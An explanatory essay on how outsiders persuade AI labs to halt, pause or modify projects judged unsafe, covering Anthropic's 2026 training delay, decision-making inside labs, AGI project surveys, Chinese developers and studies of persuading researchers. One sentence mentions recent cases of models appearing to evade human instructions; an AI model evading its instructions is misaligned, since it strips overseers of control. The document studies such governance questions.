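# Persuading AI Research Groups to Halt or Change Projects Judged Unsafe

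## What is asked of a research group, and who can say yes

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the AI company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits what people value and intend. No incident had forced the decision, and the company would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

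Since at least the early 2010s, people worried about AI have tried to get its builders to stop, delay or change projects that look unsafe. They include colleagues, employees, funders, customers and campaigners. Few of them have any legal power over the work, so they rely mostly on persuasion and pressure. Today they usually target frontier labs, the companies or institutes that train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

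A lab makes such a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data. The lab then trains it further to shape its behavior, and tests it. The lab releases the model by letting customers use it or by publishing the files needed to run it. The lab's own staff may have been using it for some time before release.

A *halt* ends a project or a line of research with no planned restart. A *pause* stops work for a set time or until a stated condition holds. A *modification* lets the project continue with added safeguards, outside checks, limits on release or a slower schedule. Anthropic's delay is a pause in one stage of one company's work, with both a date and a condition attached. Campaigners often use "pause" for something much larger. So does Amodei (2026), who means the whole field when he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,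 the essay that announced the delay, that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable." He favors pacing, the industry's word since July 2026 for deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it.

### The scale of requests

The least demanding request is for information, such as test results or notice that something has gone wrong. Providing it takes staff time and may embarrass the lab. Adding a safeguard, such as a filter against misuse, costs money and may make the product slightly worse, but the lab can still keep its schedule. Outside checks also require the lab to give up some control. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review internal data and interview staff. METR then reported, as ABC News noted, that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which gave critics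 of the company's speed a figure to cite.

A lab gives up more by delaying training than by delaying a release. A lab that holds back a release loses revenue, but it can still use the finished model internally and start on the next one. A lab that delays training has no new model to use, and everything that would have followed is delayed too. In a passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. A lab gives up even more when it drops a line of work, since people have built careers on it. The most extreme request is that a lab close. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

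This order is rough, since a year's delay of a release can easily be a greater burden than a fortnight's delay of training. Even the least demanding request, to share information, can do harm. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, report a counterintuitive finding by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and a colleague that the danger of a race gets worse when rival teams share information. So it matters whether the information goes to an evaluator or to a competitor.

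### Who decides inside a lab

A researcher can argue, refuse a task or resign. A team lead can change how an experiment runs, and sometimes decide whether it runs. The chief executive and a few senior colleagues normally decide on large training runs and releases. A board can overrule or replace the chief executive, and funders can withhold money.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades one company's written safety rules, which suggest how few people have the final say. The company promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Its executive officers, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment and judge whether the staff who recommended it made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. The review gave these decision rules 75 percent for clarity about who decides what, but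 zero for a management-level risk committee, which the company's rules do not mention.

A researcher in a company like that may become convinced that a model is dangerous and still be unable to stop it. Colleagues can take over the work, the company owns the computers, and resigning would remove the only person on the project who was worried.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes rules for a hypothetical American project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks. Any member of staff who feared imminent and extreme harm could trigger a first halt through a single designated contact. Longer pauses would need increasingly senior approval. Before training resumed, the technical teams would have to present a civilian-led board with a safety case, an evidence-based argument that continuing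 would not pose intolerable risks. The people who want to continue would therefore have to persuade the board, whereas under the company rules above the worried employee has to persuade the executives. A commercial lab would have obvious reasons to fear false alarms under such a system.

Outsiders seldom get to make their case to a chief executive in person, so they work through a *channel*, a route by which someone can affect a group's decisions, such as its staff, funders, peers or customers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) divides the incentives people can apply into social, economic, legal and AI-specific ones, and lists governments, philanthropists, industry and consumers as sources of economic incentives. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes using recruits as a channel. When they tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he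 asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" take much more interest in the practice. He is describing his own good influence, so some skepticism is warranted, but the mechanism is believable because rivals want the recruits even if they ignore Anthropic's opinions.

### Who judges a project unsafe

Developers test their own models, and some set capability thresholds in advance. Outside evaluators, employees, academics and governments form their own views, often with less information. Some people fear that criminals or terrorists will use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others fear that its makers will lose control of it, a worry strengthened by recent cases of models that appeared to evade human instructions. Some of the evidence comes from the behavior of existing models, but much of the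 rest consists of forecasts about models that nobody has trained yet, and informed people can disagree widely about these in good faith.

They disagree just as much about what would be lost by stopping. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He argues that not building AI either deprives people of such cures or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without trying to argue for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine, but objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and doubts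 that such an industry should police itself.

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter under StanislavKrym's post, put the developer's reasoning into numbers. In his example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds the technology quickly, and 60 percent if anyone else in the race does. Stopping alone then lowers the chance of a good outcome because of displacement, in which another group takes up the abandoned work. A critic could accept both figures and still want Anthropic to stop if they thought others would follow. If *q* is the chance that Anthropic's stopping ends the race, and that outcome counts as safe, the chance of things going well is *q* + 0.6(1 − *q*), which exceeds 0.8 when *q* is above one half. This calculation leaves out the cures, which Amodei would want included, and many critics think 80 percent is far too high.

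### Early plans to persuade researchers

In June 2012 the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a plan titled *Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*. To learn what moves people to act, the institute was studying scientists who had abandoned research they considered too dangerous or had turned to advocacy out of concern about their work. Its examples included Joseph Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project before the war ended, and Paul Berg, who joined a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA. The institute also proposed talking with AI researchers and writing introductory papers, and it named people worth reaching, among them Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

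One reader warned that the institute could do more harm here than anywhere else, by leading experts, who would notice its mistakes, to associate safety with cranks. The institute hoped to build its own safe AGI, and another reader called the plan propaganda to make competitors slow down. That reader added that organizations take advice more readily from customers than from competitors.

Around the same time, participants in a rationality workshop tried to estimate the value of such persuasion. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumes that one researcher, picked at random from the whole field, will have the key insight, and that humanity survives only if that person takes safety seriously. It puts the risk from AI at 10 percent, supposes that 100 good papers would win over 30 percent of researchers, and prices each paper at $100,000. On these assumptions, each dollar cuts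 the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 ÷ (100 × 100,000), or three in a billion. For seven billion people, that is about 21 expected lives per dollar, though the post mistakenly says a little over two. Its author was suspicious of so large a number.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, thought the model missed the main difficulty, which is that taking safety seriously does not teach a researcher how to build a safe AI. At best, he argued, the researcher might retire, and the next one in line would then make the same discovery, so persuasion would delay it only a little. The model's assumptions support this. If researchers arrive at the discovery in random order and a share *f* of them would stop, an average of *f*/(1 − *f*) researchers stop before someone goes ahead. That is less than half a person when *f* is 30 percent, and nine people when it is 90 percent. Another commenter pointed out that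 the problem is worse because reckless projects are likely to be faster.

There were good replies. Persuaded researchers might work on the safety problem itself, and universities had far more clever people than the institute would ever hire. Projects also differ in whether their internal institutions let them slow down or reverse course after finding a powerful but risky design, or whether they carry on out of social inertia. That last point has held up better than the rest of the debate. A few large companies have replaced the lone researcher with the key insight, so fewer developers are in line than the model assumed, and each is an organization with executives and a board.

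*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed the proposals of the time. Roman Yampolskiy and a colleague had suggested review boards like those that oversee medical research, with powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to complete bans. Legg had proposed an organization that would back promising safety-minded teams as a venture capitalist does and cut off those that made no significant progress. Others wanted to relinquish AGI research altogether. Sotala and Yampolskiy judged relinquishment not viable because nobody had ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology of this kind. Ray Kurzweil's "fine-grained" version, which would ban some dangerous aspects and let general work proceed, is closer to what people now ask when they want a lab to drop one line of work.

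Sotala and Yampolskiy were more favorable to regulation, but they thought it might fail if developers privately considered the fears overblown and followed only the letter of the rules. So it might not be enough to convince governments, because the much larger group of people working in the field may need convincing too.

### Baum's extrinsic and intrinsic measures

Baum (2017) built an argument around that weakness in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*. *Extrinsic measures* impose constraints or incentives on AI researchers so that they pursue beneficial designs even if they do not want to. Constraints require or forbid certain designs, and incentives encourage or discourage them. Common forms are government regulations and institutional policies. Because extrinsic measures are generally meant for designers who would choose otherwise, they need ways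 to check compliance and punish breaches. *Intrinsic measures* encourage researchers to want to pursue beneficial designs. Most earlier work dealt with extrinsic measures, but Baum argued that intrinsic ones are at least as important.

People's reactions to an extrinsic measure, such as a law, can decide whether it works. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Some believe a constitutional ban on flag burning would lead to more burned flags, because burning one would become a protest against the suppression of free speech. Everitt, Lea and Hutter summarize Baum's worry that AI researchers might respond to regulation by looking for ways around it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) also cites Baum's point that constraints invite pushback because they limit designers' freedom, whereas incentives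 may provoke less of it, and social approval may outlast money as a reward.

Baum also listed measures aimed directly at what researchers want. Communities can cultivate a norm of building safely, for instance through groups and conferences devoted to it. Respected messengers can make the case for safety. Allies such as car manufacturers and the military, who need AI that works safely, can offer funding and research opportunities. Speakers can stop describing AGI as a race that someone can win, since a race that neglects safety probably ends in an unsafe AGI, and they can assure researchers that a focus on safety does not threaten their jobs. Researchers who have said in public that they care about safety can be reminded of it when they act otherwise, in the hope that the discomfort will bring their beliefs into line with what they said, though it could presumably also make them regret saying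 it. Baum would attach stigma to AI that is not beneficial, yet advises treating researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things. Anyone who tries both will have to criticize a design without stigmatizing the people who work on it.

There is little evidence for this from AI itself. Baum found little prior research on promoting beneficial AI and borrowed examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. The flag-burning case is a guess about a law that does not exist. The theory also concerns the psychology of researchers, who may not make the decisions in a large company.

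The premise that designers are unwilling does not always hold. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. In Baum's terms, a developer is requesting an extrinsic measure against itself. A lab that wants to slow down but fears its competitors has reason to want such a law, because it would bind them too.

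## Which groups are open to outside influence

Four conditions determine how much outsiders can influence a research group: whether they know the project exists, whether anyone inside listens, what the group depends on that others can withhold, and how much the group would lose by complying. Anthropic describes its plans in long public essays and lets outside evaluators question its staff, while a secret project can't receive requests because outsiders don't know about it. Most groups fall between these two extremes.

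### The four conditions

Outsiders can easily miss a project. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, found six AGI projects that had been running in 2017 without a public presence, and guessed that about as many were still undetected in 2020. Some may have been hiding, while others had perhaps not yet made a website. Outsiders may also overcount, since the same survey found 39 projects that advertised a focus on AGI but showed little or no sign of working on it, possibly because the label attracts attention. Outsiders know a large company's name and products but seldom what it is currently training.

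Someone inside the group must also take the request seriously, and that depends partly on who makes it. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that leading labs in several countries slow down or pause together if they could verify one another's compliance. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, links the proposal to the company's preparations for selling shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspected an attempt to suppress cheaper open-source rivals, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had already called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing." These criticisms are not evidence about whether the danger is real, but they fit the 2012 warning that organizations take advice more readily from customers than from competitors.

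If nobody in a group will listen, outsiders may still be able to withhold something the group needs, such as staff, money, computing power, a good reputation or legal permission. Governments control legal permission and can act on it quickly. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. In Baum's terms this is an extrinsic measure. Either an extrinsic or an intrinsic measure can be enough if it outweighs what the group would lose by complying, but neither can work on a project that nobody knows about.

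How much a group loses by agreeing to a request depends on the group as well as the request. A pause that delays a university lab's next paper could make a company lose its place in the market. Fitzgerald and colleagues use the term *profit-R&D synergy* for circumstances in which long-term work on AGI makes money in the short term. They thought this synergy could determine how willing companies would be to accept restrictive rules, and in 2020 they saw only hints of it.

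### The surveys of AGI projects

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that Seth Baum directs, has twice tried to list every group in the world working to build AGI. Its first attempt, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), lists 45 projects in 30 countries. Baum compiled the list from technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings, two online lists and web searches.

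Three years later Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum added Crunchbase, a database of companies, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers as sources. They found 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from better searching, since 24 of the 39 newly listed projects had already been active in 2017. Their revised count for 2017 was 70 projects, so the field had hardly grown.

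| | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Active projects | 70 | 72 |
| Countries with a presence | 36 | 37 |
| At least partly in a private corporation | 32 | 39 |
| At least partly in a university | 21 | 15 |
| Code openly available | 32 | 33 |
| Identifiable military links | 10 | 9 |
| State a goal of benefiting humanity | 33 | 38 |
| State a goal of advancing knowledge | 28 | 26 |
| Active on safety | 16 | 18 |
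| Acknowledge safety issues only | 11 | 12 |
| Dismiss safety concerns | 4 | 4 |
| No identifiable position on safety | 39 | 38 |

Americans led 32 of the 72 projects and Chinese groups led five. Six of the nine projects with some presence in China also involved the United States, which the researchers took as a sign of cooperation more than rivalry. Thirty projects had about five full-time people or fewer. The only four large projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne.

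These findings come from published information, mostly in English, and Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that a project's stated goals may differ from its actual ones. Only three projects named profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Similarly, a group that publishes nothing about safety may be working on it privately.

The researchers also concluded that academic projects neglect safety more than corporate ones do, but their counts support this only weakly. Of the 42 purely corporate projects, 19 (45 percent) at least acknowledged safety issues, compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38 percent). One more academic project acknowledging safety issues would have closed the gap. The projects differed more by stated goal. Of the 20 with purely humanitarian goals, 11 (55 percent) acknowledged safety issues, compared with 4 of the 11 (36 percent) that aimed only at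 knowledge.

Most of the nine projects with military links did basic research, and eight named advancing knowledge as a goal. The researchers found no public evidence of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they did not address whether secret programs might exist.

The survey left out much of the work that soon became important. There were too many groups working only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's frontier models, so it included only those that said they were trying to build AGI. A careful look at Alibaba found no AGI project there, but the Chinese company's Qwen models have since helped narrow the gap with the leading American ones. Anthropic is not among the 72 projects.

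In 2020 the largest projects had more than 100 full-time staff. In May 2026, according to Fudan University, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion. The survey found only hints of profit, but the profit has now arrived. A campaigner who wants to reach the frontier now has far fewer than 72 organizations to approach, and nearly all of them are easy to find, but stopping would cost any of them far more.

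### Six kinds of group

The table below applies the four conditions to six kinds of group, assuming someone asks each to pause its main project for six months. The entries are rough judgments, and individual groups will differ.

| Group | Do outsiders know? | Does anyone inside listen? | What can others withhold? | Cost of a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory | Usually, from its papers | Often the lead researcher, who also decides | Grants, students, ethics approval | Low, except for junior staff |
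| Listed company | Products yes, unreleased models only partly | Many employees, few of whom decide | Staff, customers, capital, chips, permission to sell | Very high |
| Founder-controlled private company | As much as the founder chooses | The founder or nobody | Staff, chips, the next round of funding | High, but the founder can choose to bear it |
| Open-source collective | Almost everything | Maintainers, who cannot bind users | Hosting, donated computing, models to build on | Low, but copies stay in use |
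| Chinese company | Models and papers yes, dealings with the state less so | Some technical staff, and compliance staff if the state asks | State approval, advanced chips, foreign customers | High |
| Classified military program | Hardly anything | Commanders and cleared contractors | Public funds, contractors' staff and models | High if a rival may be continuing |

University laboratories are in one respect the easiest groups to influence, because a small project may depend on one person. Fitzgerald and colleagues attribute the fall in the number of academic projects between 2017 and 2020 mainly to leaders leaving. Even a project at Singapore's main defense research agency seems to have become inactive when its leader left. Persuading such a leader to stop may therefore end the project. But many of the academics who left moved to other AI projects, so the field kept their skills. University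 projects can also have military funding. Soar, a long-running project at the University of Michigan, received government money for military technology, and its spinoff company advertises military applications.

A listed company such as Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014, depends on more outsiders than any other group in the table, but it is harder to influence than this suggests because most of those outsiders want new models. Fudan University notes that in the week of Anthropic's call for a collective pause, Google released a model and Meta launched an AI agent for businesses. The call had no immediate effect on their schedules, but both companies had presumably planned these launches long before, so the timing shows little about how they weighed the request.

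In a founder-controlled company, one person can agree to halt or change a project. GoodAI, a Prague company led by computer-game entrepreneur Marek Rosa, explicitly rejected profit as a goal. After the 2017 survey came out, Rosa suggested further projects for the next edition and commented on its draft. A founder who reads and responds to a think tank's report on the risks of his own field is about as reachable as anyone could hope. If the founder does not care about the risks, the same concentration of power makes persuasion harder, because there may be no board to appeal to.

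Open-source projects are the most visible and among the hardest to stop. OpenCog, which Ben Goertzel leads, publishes its code, so anyone with a copy could continue the work even if its maintainers agreed to stop. Some projects would also see a request to stop as an attack on their purpose. MARAGI and SingularityNET, two others in the survey, have argued that anyone should be able to use AGI research. However, volunteers can rarely afford to train a frontier model, so the most capable open systems usually start from *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for others to download and modify. The practical time to persuade these developers is before they publish the parameters.

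Classified programs fail the first condition almost by definition. An outsider's best hope is to influence the contractor, but the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 suggests that contractors have limited leverage. According to Fudan University, the Defense Department wanted to remove two contract restrictions that barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On February 27, the president directed federal agencies to suspend use of its technology, and the defense secretary designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic said this would cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

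On May 1, nine weeks later, the department announced agreements with eight other firms, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks, replacing the product its supplier had withheld. These agreements concern the use of models, and suppliers might be harder to replace if a military wanted something built specially for it. Even so, one contractor's refusal changes little when others are willing. Several contractors, or their employees, would have to refuse together. Legislators who control a program's budget can ask questions that outsiders cannot, if someone tells them what to ask about.

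### Chinese developers

China now has at least seven capable AI developers, according to *Red Lines* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank that regards them as a threat to American security. They publish open-weight models that anyone can download. Western discussions of a pause often mention China only as the reason it cannot work, but the country has too many capable developers for that to be enough.

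CNAS argues that the Communist Party collapses the boundaries between state, military and private sector, which would make the Party the only audience that matters. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), based on a visit to China's main AI conference in July, describes more varied relations between labs and the state. Lab leaders said the government had not pressured them to stop publishing their models, though press reports said officials were considering restrictions on exporting the best ones. Startups planning to expand abroad often resisted officials who wanted to buy a stake, because state ownership could harm them in foreign markets. DeepSeek, perhaps the best-known Chinese lab, is already partly state-owned.

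The visitors found that Chinese frontier labs generally follow government rules on safety and do not make it a research priority of their own. Those rules mostly concern information security and political content, so Graylin and colleagues thought proposals about losing control of AI would probably fail. They saw better prospects for joint work against criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. A state-affiliated think tank had earlier ranked loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI.

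That may already be changing. In September 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks. The same issue covered a staged release of the model GLM-5.3, and issues in October covered a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Moonshot's Kimi models for cyberattacks. The companies' measures are all modifications rather than pauses, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the companies acted out of conviction, for commercial reasons or because they expected new rules.

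Formal promises have a mixed record. China Daily reported in February 2026 that seventeen Chinese companies had made voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments they made at an international summit in Seoul, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of pledges. Signatories elsewhere also had an uneven record of compliance.

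Concordia AI tries to reach these companies from inside China. In 2025, it and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models, with a detailed process that developers could follow. It also independently tests models and publishes the results on its own platform, which gives developers a reason to care how they compare. At the July conference, it hosted a forum where Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning who now warns of its dangers, discussed open-weight models and self-improving AI with the Chinese scholars Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan. Chinese scientists can hear the arguments from peers instead of rival companies at such meetings, but nobody who attends is obliged to act on them.

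Outsiders can also work through official bodies. In February 2025 China launched an association that describes itself as a counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that little had been publicly reported about it. The country's main standards body has since set up a working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a state-backed research academy, invites companies to register for safety tests. A lab that treats safety as a matter of compliance will pay attention to whoever writes the standard, so a foreign scientist may do more good by helping to draft a test than by lobbying the lab.

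Outsiders also have material leverage over Chinese labs. The labs still train their frontier models largely on advanced foreign chips, accessed through partners abroad, and earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign customers. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that the chip restrictions harm safety because labs short of computing power skimp on testing. Those people had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible for a lab that must choose between another training run and a week of tests.

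Chinese contacts most wanted companies removed from American sanctions and export-control lists. Graylin, one of the visitors, suggests delisting a few firms as a conditional pilot, alongside shared tests and a shared vocabulary for incidents. He cites as precedent the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how to avoid accidents even though they expected to remain adversaries. But the people he met doubted that the United States would honor an agreement, and that doubt would weaken any promise to reward restraint.

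The US and Chinese governments had launched a dialogue on AI by May 2026, according to Concordia AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold further talks in November on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to a nuclear hotline. But ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the steps toward cooperation. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

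A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel connects governments, so a worried engineer at a Chinese lab would first have to convince an official. An alert only tells the other side that something has gone wrong, so it helps with persuasion indirectly. A government that learns of a serious incident abroad has a reason to question its own labs about the same danger, and it can do so without trusting the other side's motives.

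### Are the easiest groups to persuade the ones that least need it?

Since concern about safety makes a group more likely to listen, persuasion may mostly reach people who already agree. The 2020 survey gives this some support. DeepMind and OpenAI belonged to a cluster of companies that stated humanitarian goals and worked on safety, and the two were already cooperating on safety research. Rosa and Goertzel, who both commented on drafts of the survey, led projects with an interest in safety. Over half of the projects had no identifiable position on safety, so outsiders had no public statement to hold them to. The survey did not include classified programs.

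If the groups that agree to a request would often have acted anyway, counting them overstates the effect of persuasion. Suppose, as an invented example, that a campaign raises a worried lab's chance of adding a safeguard from 90 to 95 percent, and an indifferent lab's chance from 10 to 30 percent. The indifferent lab will probably still refuse, but the campaign has had four times as much effect there, 20 percentage points compared with 5. Campaigners who want visible victories may therefore choose the wrong targets.

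A group can care about safety and still do dangerous work. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the most safety-minded projects of 2020 and also among the four largest. Anthropic today accepts more outside scrutiny than most of its rivals while improving its models very fast. Someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too quickly has more reason to persuade Anthropic than to persuade a five-person laboratory that is indifferent to safety. Anthropic is receptive to requests for evaluators but much less so to requests to halt, which Amodei rejects.

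Indifference does not always mean resistance, either. Only four of the 72 projects in the survey openly dismissed concerns about safety. Some of those that said nothing about safety may never have received a serious request, and making one would take little effort. The Chinese companies that treat safety as compliance are a stronger counterexample, because they can change their conduct without first changing their minds. However, they will tend to address only the dangers that matter to somebody with power over them. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the frontier models it monitors, while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

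## Changing researchers' minds by argument

Before acting on a warning about a project, a researcher must pay attention to the warning, believe that the danger is real, that their own project adds to it, and that stopping or changing the project would help, and be willing to accept what they would lose by doing so. Some people drop out at every step. Studies of AI researchers suggest that getting their attention is fairly easy and that many accept at least part of the argument about danger, but that most of those who accept it carry on as before.

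Suppose 80 percent of researchers listen, and half of those who remain drop out at each of the four later steps. Then 0.8 × 0.5⁴, or 5 percent, act. A campaigner who argues only about whether AI is dangerous is working on one of the five steps. If better evidence raised the share who believe in the danger from 50 to 75 percent, the total would rise only to 7.5 percent. Nobody has measured all these shares, and people can skip steps, as when someone adds a safeguard because colleagues expect it.

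### What a conversation can change

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, who has worked on drawing machine-learning researchers into AI safety, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose nearly all of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. One of Gates's arguments was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who responded to it, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 did both.

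Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later. Fifty-one percent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15 percent said it had led them to do anything new at work. Fewer than a third of those whose beliefs changed therefore acted on them, even if everyone who acted had also changed their beliefs, and doing something new at work is much easier than giving up a project. The true effect may be smaller, because the researchers were answering the person who had made the argument to them and Gates had no comparison group.

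Gates (2022) writes in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that it helps an interviewer to be friendly and conscientious, know the arguments well and have a way to reach researchers. It is harder to predict which researchers will respond. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for traits that would predict whether a conversation had lasting effects, but found the process too messy to publish in full.

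Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI evaluator Apollo Research, had between 100 and 200 conversations about AI safety while he was a student in Tübingen, mostly with doctoral students. Most people were more open than he had expected. They asked questions, and many wanted to know how they could contribute. However, Hobbhahn (2022) reported in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* that even those who agreed that the problem was very important rarely changed what they did. They often preferred to describe their existing research in the language of AI safety. He eventually stopped trying to convert people and settled for explaining why some researchers work on the problem.

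He asked academics to take up safety research, and Gates also asked about interest in such work. Neither asked anyone to stop a project. A doctoral student can move toward safety research without giving up a career, so these results probably overstate how often argument alone would stop a project.

Hobbhahn found students the most receptive and postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he spoke with only a handful of professors. He suggests that the senior researchers were dismissive because their status depends on their current field, they had little reason to defer to a student, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* also found more sympathy for alignment research among people with at most five years' experience. The people who are easiest to persuade are therefore usually those with the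 least authority to stop a project.

Newcomers to the subject also changed their views most at a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 attendees' estimates, before and after the event, of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if its developers went largely unimpeded. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

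Few of these people were AI researchers, and they had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Their median estimate was already about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers who answered a similar question in a large 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. They also answered right after the event, and the speaker was one of the study's two authors. Still, a very blunt message did not put off the newcomers in that room.

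### The messenger and the framing

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns asked about 28 randomly selected machine-learning conference authors to rate eight introductory texts and talks on AI safety by how much they liked, agreed with and learned from them. The participants gave the highest ratings to *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They gave the lowest to essays or talks by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith that argue most directly that AI could be catastrophic, although people already worried about AI tend to admire both. They wanted to hear from other AI researchers and asked for empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

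The ratings do not show which text persuaded anyone. Commenters under the study's LessWrong version pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely argue for AI risk, so a text on another subject could have been rated highest. One guessed that a typical researcher would read the posts and continue their career unaffected. Another suspected that the authors' standing explained the ratings, since the same claim can seem insightful from someone a reader respects and speculative from a stranger. Showing the same texts under different names would test this, but Gates and Burns kept the real names.

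Hobbhahn gives similar advice. He found that people were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with human extinction, and more likely to be interested when he opened with a technical problem, such as how to control a system or understand what it is doing internally. He also advises offering researchers something related to their current work. Extinction often came up in these conversations anyway after about half an hour, but a listener who leaves after ten minutes will not have heard a reason to stop.

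One commenter on the reading study objected that choosing arguments by how well they persuade works equally well for false claims. Another replied that it is fair to start with points a listener can easily accept, as long as they are all true. That seems right about the order in which to present points, but a campaigner who wants a project halted and talks only about interpretability is hiding that goal.

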